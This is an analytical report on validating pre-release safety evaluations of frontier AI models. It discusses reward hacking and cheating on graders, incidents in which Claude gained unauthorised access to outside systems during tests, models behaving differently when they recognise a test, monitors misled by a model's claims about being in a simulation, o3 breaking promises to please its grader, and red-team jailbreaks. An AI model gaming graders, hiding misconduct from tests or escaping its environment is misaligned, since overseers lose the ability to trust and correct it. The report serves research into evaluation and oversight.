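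The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The last column below shows the stricter score expected from the single-try score if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
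| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did better than predicted because their errors clustered on particular questions. So the developer cannot calculate consistency from a single-try score and has to run the repeats. Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

Wording matters as well as repetition. Among the twelve best models, most of the question families with any failure had failures on only one of their four variants. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although a manual check had found nothing wrong with it. A behaviour test with only one version of each situation could easily miss a failure like that.

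These figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and they did not have to answer each one sixteen times.

Tests of AI agents show a similar instability. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), overall scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the test, but only 79% of individual runs got the same verdict in all three repeats. Averaging removes most of that noise from a ranking, but if a developer's pass rule allows no failures, a single unstable verdict can decide the release.

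### Weak elicitation

A model may score badly on a dangerous task because the testers gave it the wrong tools or too little time to reason. The simplest check is to increase the reasoning effort and see whether the score rises. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its rate of sixteen correct answers rose from 63.1% to 80.5%.

The size of the gain varies too much for a developer to estimate it from another test. On mathematical and rule-following questions, the same change raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on questions about images it added only three points. Gemini 4 Neon gained almost nothing overall, while GPT-6.2 Astra improved by at least 18 points. A developer that wants to claim its model cannot do something should keep raising the budget until the score levels off, and report the score at every budget tested.

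Testers can also look at how the failed attempts ended. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit before answering in only 2% of attempts, but this affected nearly 15% of the question families. If a model was still working when the harness stopped it, the failure is poor evidence that it couldn't do the task.

### Broken and leaked tasks

A broken task has a wrong official answer, an ambiguous question or an impossible goal. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a task that omits a file path the grader requires, so the test measures guesswork.

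Such faults can be common even in a careful project. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 families of questions and removed 64 because too few people could answer the original. An audit of the remaining 251 removed another 115, or 46%, for problems such as ambiguity and incorrect answers. Their method probably selected for bad questions, because a model will always seem to fail a question whose official answer is wrong. Developers who build hard tests from tasks that current models fail run the same risk.

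Broken tasks can reverse a release decision. In the invented break-in test, the model broke into 62 of 200 servers, or 31%, which is below the threshold of 35%. If a fault made the code word unreachable on 30 of the servers, the model broke into 62 of the 170 working ones, or 36%, which is above the threshold. Before the test, somebody other than the task's author should solve every task with the tools the model will have. Afterwards, people should examine the tasks that every model failed.

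Tasks can also leak into the model's training data. In a capability test, a leak usually makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. In a safeguard test, a leak can make the model look safer than it is, because the model may refuse the familiar prompts but comply with new ones.

If test tasks have leaked, a model may score higher on them than on new tasks of equal difficulty. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates* found an average difference of 2.7 points between its public and held-out tasks, which is little sign of a leak. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. A developer needs to keep its held-out tasks from the training team as well as the public, and should search the training data for them before the final run.

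### Answers that satisfy the grader without doing the task

An agent can get a passing grade by finding the hidden answers, exploiting a bug in the test or altering the program that checks its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

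Cheating can make a score unusable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long people need to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for this model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR did not consider any of the figures reliable.

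Counting every cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them all as failures may hide a dangerous ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task without it. The developer should choose the main method in its protocol, report the score both ways, and rerun the affected tasks after closing the loophole. If the release claim concerns the model's behaviour, the cheating also counts as evidence about that claim.

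People have to read successful runs as well as failures to find cheating, and the model's written reasoning often helps. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a nonprofit research institute, cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. A monitor that looked only for such statements would miss the other 28%, so testers also need to check what the model did and what state it left the system in.

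### Anthropic's transcript searches

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for tests in which Claude had reached the internet when it should have been cut off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

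A fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic explained in a later assessment that it had relied on an AI agent's search to save time, and that the search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found the set, which included the incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

The first search missed the incident because the reviewer never received the relevant transcripts. Even grading every transcript it did receive correctly would not have caught the incident, and neither would checking a random sample of the cleared transcripts. The remedy is to compile a complete list of test runs from billing or server records and compare it with the list of screened transcripts.

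Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but a search that finds four out of four incidents could still have a sensitivity as low as 47%. The company could have estimated the sensitivity much better by planting 100 realistic examples among the transcripts. If the search had found all of them, its sensitivity would probably be at least 97%.

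Anthropic also tested newer monitors on the first three incidents. The monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness missed one incident because they treated the model's statements that it was in a simulation as true. Any grader that sees the tested model's explanation has this weakness. Kelly and colleagues removed the reasoning before grading, which suits questions with a known answer. For an agent, a grader could judge the record of its actions first and read the explanation afterwards.

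A congressional letter from Rep. Casar's office notes that nothing in the company's response to earlier questions suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. The first search began because of another company's disclosure, and the missing set surfaced because an outside evaluator was about to receive the records.

### When an AI model reviews the safety evidence

Developers can also ask an AI model to review the whole case for a release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of its section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and the model took 24 minutes to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

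Claude called the section candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. It judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail, but it published the report anyway.

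Claude's review added information that outsiders could not easily have supplied, because Claude could compare the draft with the company's records. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR based their review of the same section solely on the internal version of the report. Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the stated risk level had been "genuinely contested inside the company". An AI reviewer can read far more than a person in the time available, and a developer can show it material too sensitive to send outside.

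But Claude checked whether the draft reflected what Anthropic knew, while the METR reviewers asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. A report can match the company's records even if those records contain too little evidence to support its conclusion.

Claude was also not independent. Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and controlled what was published. The reviewer, Mythos 5, was also one of the main models under assessment. The review included a general acknowledgement that a Claude model was reviewing claims about Claude models. Any hidden fault in Mythos 5 could have affected its review. It might also have detected that it was taking part in a safety assessment and behaved accordingly. Using another company's model would remove some of these problems,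 but the developer would still select the documents and the questions.

A criticism from an AI reviewer is useful when a person can trace it to a document and confirm it, whoever built the model. A favourable verdict is much weaker evidence unless the developer knows how often the reviewer overlooks problems. The developer could measure this by deleting the descriptions of ten known problems from a copy of the draft and counting how many the reviewer reports as missing. It should also publish the reviewer's instructions and the results of every run, because a developer that runs the reviewer five times could otherwise publish only the most favourable result.

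## Check whether the model behaves differently when tested

Even with a validated grader and repaired tasks, a developer may learn little from a test if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. In the weapons test, the model might refuse all 3,000 prompts because they read like exam questions, then help a real novice whose request is worded less formally. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual, so the developer has to measure both whether the model recognises tests and whether this changes its behaviour.

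Diagnostic software has no close equivalent to a model that behaves differently when tested, since IDx-DR gives the same result whoever sends the photograph. Medical programs can still learn misleading cues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Testing at other hospitals exposes that fault, but testing a frontier model in a new setting may not help, because the new setting can also look like a test.

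The nearest industrial parallel is the Volkswagen diesel scandal of 2015. The cars' engine software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed this. Researchers discovered it by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen designed its software to recognise the tests, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

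### How often models recognise a test

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. The AUC (the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than their predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

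Developers' own tests may be easier to spot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each of six kinds of test. It mistook only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests.

Researchers also count how often a model writes in its reasoning, unprompted, that it may be in a test. GPT-5.2 did so in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The rate can rise as a side effect of other training. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the rate on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness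 to nearly the level of US models within months.

### Recognition that a model never states

According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 16% of samples GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it was being tested, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often.

OpenAI faced the same ambiguity with o3. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, o3 reasoned about graders and oversight in 54.9% of runs late in capability training, but in only 2.7% in the released version. Misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or to leave that reasoning unwritten.

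Researchers can look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found stated recognition at a rate of 0.8% and unstated recognition at 6.5%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) covers six open-weight models. In every model, an internal signal separated test prompts from ordinary chat with an AUC above 0.7, but at least 93.9% of the answers showed no awareness of being tested. The signal also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

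A low rate of stated recognition is therefore weak evidence of how often a model recognises tests. The internal measurements are also uncertain, because an AUC of 0.7 is modest and Heidari and colleagues' test prompts differed from ordinary chat in subject as well as purpose. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often any frontier model recognises a test without saying so.

### What recognition does to behaviour

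To measure how thinking it is in a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers change whether the model thinks so and keep the task the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning to remove or insert statements that the model was in a test, then counted covert actions, such as hiding information from a supervisor. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes telling the model, in one sentence added to a task with a tempting way to cheat, that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour".

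| Change | Model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove statements of recognition | o3 | 13.2% | 24.2% | Apollo Research |
| Insert statements of recognition | o3 | 24.5% | 18.6% | Apollo Research |
| Add the sentence about a benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | peralice |
| Add the sentence about a benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | peralice |

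In these experiments, recognizing that they were being tested made the models behave better, so an ordinary test would understate the danger. But peralice tried only one task over a couple of days and calls the result very tentative.

Models can also do worse in tests than in comparable real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they compared on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning or restriction. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially. A wrong description moved the score in the opposite direction from a correct one. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since peralice's sentence hinted at what the test was measuring.

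A developer can use the same method as a quick check by running a sample of its tasks in three versions: unchanged, with a correct description of the test's purpose, and with a wrong one. If the scores differ, the main result depends partly on what the model infers about the test's purpose.

### Models that try to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined a related problem, which is that a model may behave well because it has learned to do whatever its grader rewards. Such a model is indistinguishable from one that follows the developer's intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

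The researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what OpenAI's grader rewarded and what its leadership wanted. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and the leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate.

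Each copy then took a coding test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late version of o3 from the same capability training run, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
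|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tried beliefs about trivial coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, the later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed much less when the documents set users against the leadership, which suggests that the models had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to invented documents in general.

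On the honesty test, the late version would score 91% or 13% depending on what it believed about the grader. That makes its score weak evidence of how it will behave when it thinks nobody is grading it, or that the grader wants something else. More realistic tests solve only part of this problem, because the model may also form beliefs about who is monitoring its real work.

The exact rates do not apply to released models, which also go through safety training. The study covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method is also hard to use as a routine check, because a small gap could mean either that the model is trustworthy or that the documents did not work.

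### How METR weighed the problem

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to carry out sabotage that led to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR marked itself "Uncertain" about one of Anthropic's main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

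Anthropic had relied heavily on simulated scenarios, including traps that gave the model a chance to misbehave. METR expected models to recognise the scenarios as artificial and thought the results "not very informative" without knowing how often that happened and what effect it had. METR also knew of minor misconduct that the tests had missed. It concluded that Anthropic's case was weaker for three of the eight routes to catastrophe in the report: deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and sabotaging government decisions.

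METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a developer cannot have it before release. It also depends on someone noticing incidents, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January intrusion.

METR recommended that Anthropic measure both whether evaluation awareness is present and how it affects the model's behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the company still reports mainly whether it is present. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs that the model recognized it was being tested were linked to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the system card gives little or no estimate of whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how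 much, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the safety results.

### Realistic tests and real conversations

The developer can make its tests more realistic and check the improvement by asking a model to distinguish the tests from real use. Realism is hardest to achieve when testing agents, because simulated tools have to respond as the real ones would. Williams and colleagues had one AI model simulate the tools and another try to pick the real transcript from each pair. At first, the second model wrongly picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator more information, such as a copy of the original code and records of past tool responses, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

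They also tested new models on real conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the resulting transcripts as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations.

After a release, the developer can compare these predictions with real use, much as researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. Across several releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating in which the model used its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per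 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

Replaying conversations works better for testing common misbehaviour than rare dangers. If one conversation in 100,000 (an invented figure) includes a request for help with a biological weapon, 300,000 replayed conversations will contain about three. The hypothetical developer would still need its 3,000 written prompts, though it could model their style on real messages.

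### Setting aside the runs that show recognition

Suppose all 3,000 answers in the weapons test are harmless, but the model shows signs of recognizing the test in 30% of the runs. The developer might set those 900 runs aside and rely on the rest. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate from the remaining 2,100 runs is 0.14%, above the limit of 0.1%, so the model fails. The developer would need to start with about 4,300 prompts to have 3,000 left.

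Setting runs aside can also bias the result, because the model may recognise some kinds of prompt as tests more often than others. For example, half of the prompts might be blunt requests for a weapon and half indirect, and the model might recognise 750 of the blunt ones and 150 of the indirect ones. Only 750 of the remaining 2,100 prompts would then be blunt, so the bound of 0.14% would apply to a different mix of requests from the one in the release claim. For blunt requests alone, the bound would be 0.4%.

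Setting aside runs in which the model recognises the test could also bias the results in the developer's favour. A model may give a dangerous answer because it treats the scenario as fictional and without real consequences. Excluding that run would remove a genuine failure, so dangerous answers should count whether or not the model recognised the test. The remaining runs may also include some in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it, and the monitor that checks for recognition makes mistakes, as any grader does.

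The developer should decide in its protocol how to handle runs in which the model recognises that it is being tested. It could report results for all runs together and separately for runs with and without recognition, then replace the recognised prompts with more natural ones covering the same kinds of request. It could also compare the two groups on a version of the model with weaker safeguards, which would fail often enough to show whether recognition affects the answers.

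### Access to the model's reasoning and internals

An outside evaluator who sees only a model's answers cannot tell good behaviour from behaviour put on for the test. Apollo Research notes that its experiment on o3 depended on editing the model's written reasoning. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test, and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. An evaluator with ordinary access can neither edit a model's reasoning nor suppress its internal signals.

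Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to get the model's full written reasoning, its internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. If the developer has a tool for suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, evaluators should get that too. More generally, they should have the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

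This access is risky because a model's reasoning and internals contain trade secrets, and a version with fewer safeguards would be dangerous if somebody stole it. Apollo Research suggests working in protected, isolated test environments, but doesn't estimate their cost and leaves the technical details to researchers. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it tests models for the major developers. It overstates its case when it says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness always materially affects results, because Hsu and Arnesen found no significant effect from simply telling a model that it was in a test.

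The request for equal access is the most persuasive part. If a developer has already suppressed the model's recognition that it is being tested, letting a vetted evaluator repeat the experiment under supervision adds fairly little risk. The result would still need careful interpretation, since suppressing an internal signal may change more than recognition. The developer should also avoid training the model to remove signs of this recognition, because OpenAI warns that this may only make them harder to detect.

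## Have the tests repeated outside the company

Once outside evaluators have access to a model, they can review the developer's method, rerun its tests, or test the same claim in their own way. Only the last is strictly external validation, which means repeating a measurement on data, tasks or settings that the developer did not choose or train on. In external validation, Epic's first sepsis model did much worse on Michigan's patients than Epic had reported.

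### Reviewing, rerunning and testing afresh

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments sorts them by purpose. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own assessment by reviewing its methods, rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning as a whole. In robustness assessments, they test the same claims with their own methods. In supplementation, outside experts or staff help with the developer's own testing, which adds skill but little independent checking.

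| Outside work | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Method review | A weapons test that really measures textbook biology | Faults that appear only when the test runs |
| Replication | Coding errors, lucky runs, sensitivity to small changes in prompts | A bad design, which a faithful rerun repeats |
| Holistic review | Unstated assumptions and selective use of evidence | Safeguards that work less well than their documentation suggests |
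| Independent testing | Dangers that the developer's tests were not built to find | The cause of a different score, if the tasks and the set-up both changed |

Suppose the hypothetical developer reports no harmful answers to its 3,000 weapons prompts, and an evaluator reruns the same prompts and also finds none. A coding error or a lucky run looks less likely, but the upper bound on the failure rate stays near 0.1%, because second attempts at the same prompts add little information. If the evaluator instead writes 3,000 prompts of its own and finds no failures, the bound falls to about 3/6,000, or 0.05%, provided both sets resemble the requests in the release claim.

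If the evaluator finds six failures on its own prompts and none on the developer's, somebody has to explain the difference. If the two sets were the same size and equally hard, the chance of all six failures being in the evaluator's set would be (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. The developer may have trained the model on prompts like its own, or the evaluator's prompts may be harder than real requests. Specialists can compare the two sets to investigate.

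Full replication is expensive, so assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They also need a definite claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while companies make few structured claims that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute.

### Why OpenAI chose a method review for gpt-oss

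OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers learned in training) and train it further to remove its refusals. OpenAI therefore did this itself before release to see whether a malicious user could bring the model up to the "High" level of its safety framework in biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that these experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major developers have. The company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments. Over several weeks it gave the assessors records of the test runs and details of the training, and it changed the final training process after their recommendations. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

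The published responses are a good model for other developers. But a review of the methods could not have caught a mistake in how OpenAI ran the training, and no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The shortage of infrastructure is a fair reason for outsiders not to run the whole experiment, but they could still have chosen some of the training data and written a hidden final test. OpenAI could then have run the training and the test on its own computers.

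### Hidden test sets

An evaluator can keep its tasks secret from the developer, run them on each new model and report the scores. A developer that has never seen the tasks cannot train on them, even by accident. SecureBio keeps private tasks of this kind.

Test questions are hard to keep secret because proprietary models normally run on the developer's computers, where the developer could record every prompt. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives this as the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not on the fully hidden one. The UK AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. OpenAI offers to retain no data when an evaluation requires it.

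An evaluator cannot easily verify such a promise, but it can look for signs of a leak. It splits its prompts at random into two halves and runs only one half on the first model. It runs both halves on the next model. If that model gives harmful answers to 1% of the used prompts and 5% of the unused ones, the used prompts have probably leaked. This check uses up the second half, so the evaluator has to keep writing new prompts.

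The developer should not control the organisation that holds the hidden tasks. For weapons tasks, the holder should probably be a government institute, since the tasks may contain dangerous information. A developer can give its own hidden set to a separate team, which protects against accidental training on the tasks but gives outsiders little extra assurance. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the tasks harder to find, so a second outside group should solve and check them, and the holder should publish some of them after retiring them.

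### Protecting both sides' secrets

Bucknall and colleagues call the wider difficulty a mutual privacy problem. It arises when the evaluator and the model's owner each need something the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the owner guards closely, while the owner may need the prompts that produced dangerous answers to fix it.

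Often one side can give the other what it needs without revealing the whole secret. An evaluator needs to know that it tested the version the public will get, but it doesn't need to know how that version differs from the last one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that discloses nothing else. A dishonest developer could still put the same identifier on a safer version for the test and a more useful one for customers, so the evaluator should rerun some of its tasks on the public product after release and compare the results.

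The developer needs enough detail to repair a weakness. The evaluator can describe the type of request that succeeded, share a few examples and keep the rest for a retest, because any example it discloses is of little use in later tests.

Charnock and colleagues describe ways to protect the model itself. Evaluators can study its internal activity through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site with temporary accounts. Both sides could also use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can run the model on the test tasks without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Enclaves still require everyone to be online at once, and related cryptographic tools are too inefficient for routine use on large models. For now, evaluators depend mostly on contracts and controlled interfaces.

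### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it with filters on or off, read its written reasoning, use a helpful-only version and earlier training versions | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
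| AL2 | Train it on the evaluator's data, see the probability of each possible next token and the filters' responses | Detailed internal test methods, tool and sampling settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal activity, examine the filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

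Evaluators need access to the model with safeguards off as well as on, so they can measure its abilities and learn how much of the protection depends on a filter that an attacker might get around.

Some tests take far fewer runs when evaluators can see token probabilities. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can read the 70% from a single run, while one that can only collect answers would need about 100 runs to estimate it to within nine percentage points. Reading the probabilities works best when the model answers immediately, because a model that reasons first may reason differently each time.

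Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies because existing technical and legal controls could handle most of the security risk. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3's full access to internals on a closed model.

### How much time evaluators get

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, set similar terms in its AEF-1 standard and checklist, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025. According to AEF-1, evaluators often need at least 20 business days for substantially novel systems. The standard also calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristics being tested, and for relevant information such as the model's standing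 instructions, internal results and known vulnerabilities.

Documented test windows are usually shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects them from public reports up to April 2026. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its work. The last row below comes from SecureBio's own report.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time before release |
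|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access for four weeks, three of them spent on the evaluation |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
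| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | About three weeks from first access, with one week on the updated versions |

METR's access to GPT-5 began exactly 20 business days before release. Many developers and evaluators publish no dates, so the list may not be typical. But on this evidence, most tests allow too little time to meet even AL1.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* estimates that light automated testing takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard testing adds manual work and takes another one to two weeks. The most intensive tests, with full expert red teaming and sometimes studies of human users, can take several weeks. A worrying result at one tier leads to testing at the next. With three working days, an evaluator could run the light tests but would have no time to follow up on any findings.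 Apollo Research also had early access to Opus 4.6 and decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

Evaluators can save time by preparing early. The UK institute writes and reviews its experiments and outlines its report before it receives a model. It has also considered doing most of its testing on a similar model that is available sooner, though it does not yet know how similar the two must be. A longer testing period would also give evaluators more time, but the developer may keep changing the model during it. It is probably best to test a nearly finished version at length, then rerun the decisive tests on the exact version the public will get.

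### Where developers and evaluators want different things

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations recommends matching the harness to the claim. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible set-up. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack that a specified kind of attacker could manage.

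When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, for example, its red team found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reapplied the jailbreak throughout long tasks. Testers using simple prompts could easily have missed how far a skilled attacker might get.

OpenAI also wants reports to include the expected cost per success, where evaluators can measure it. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. Reports should also explain how evaluators checked for refusals, cheating, leaked or broken tasks, and deliberate underperformance.

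OpenAI's technical advice is good, but its own models are among those being tested. It asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline in Codex, which makes sense because many users work there. It also suggests Codex as a common harness for comparing different companies' models, but Codex might favour the OpenAI models designed to work with it. Evaluators should use at least one other harness for such comparisons.

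Developers and outside evaluators are also likely to disagree about budgets. OpenAI warns that an unrealistically large budget could exaggerate the danger of an attack. That is true, but a developer benefits from a small budget, and an evaluator may gain attention from a dramatic result. Before the test, they should agree on a range based on what a real attacker could afford, then report the results across that range.

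The UK institute wants technical discussions with the developer's staff but does not want to disclose its full methods. It also considers the science too immature for its tests to certify a model as safe, whereas a developer would naturally like to present an outside test as an endorsement. The OpenAI playbook sets no minimum testing time and does not commit the company to acting on what evaluators find. Evaluators may be reluctant to press for either if they hope to be given access again. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the prospect of future access can influence their current work.

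### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. The researchers gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

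Of the 179 findings that met the study's predefined criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

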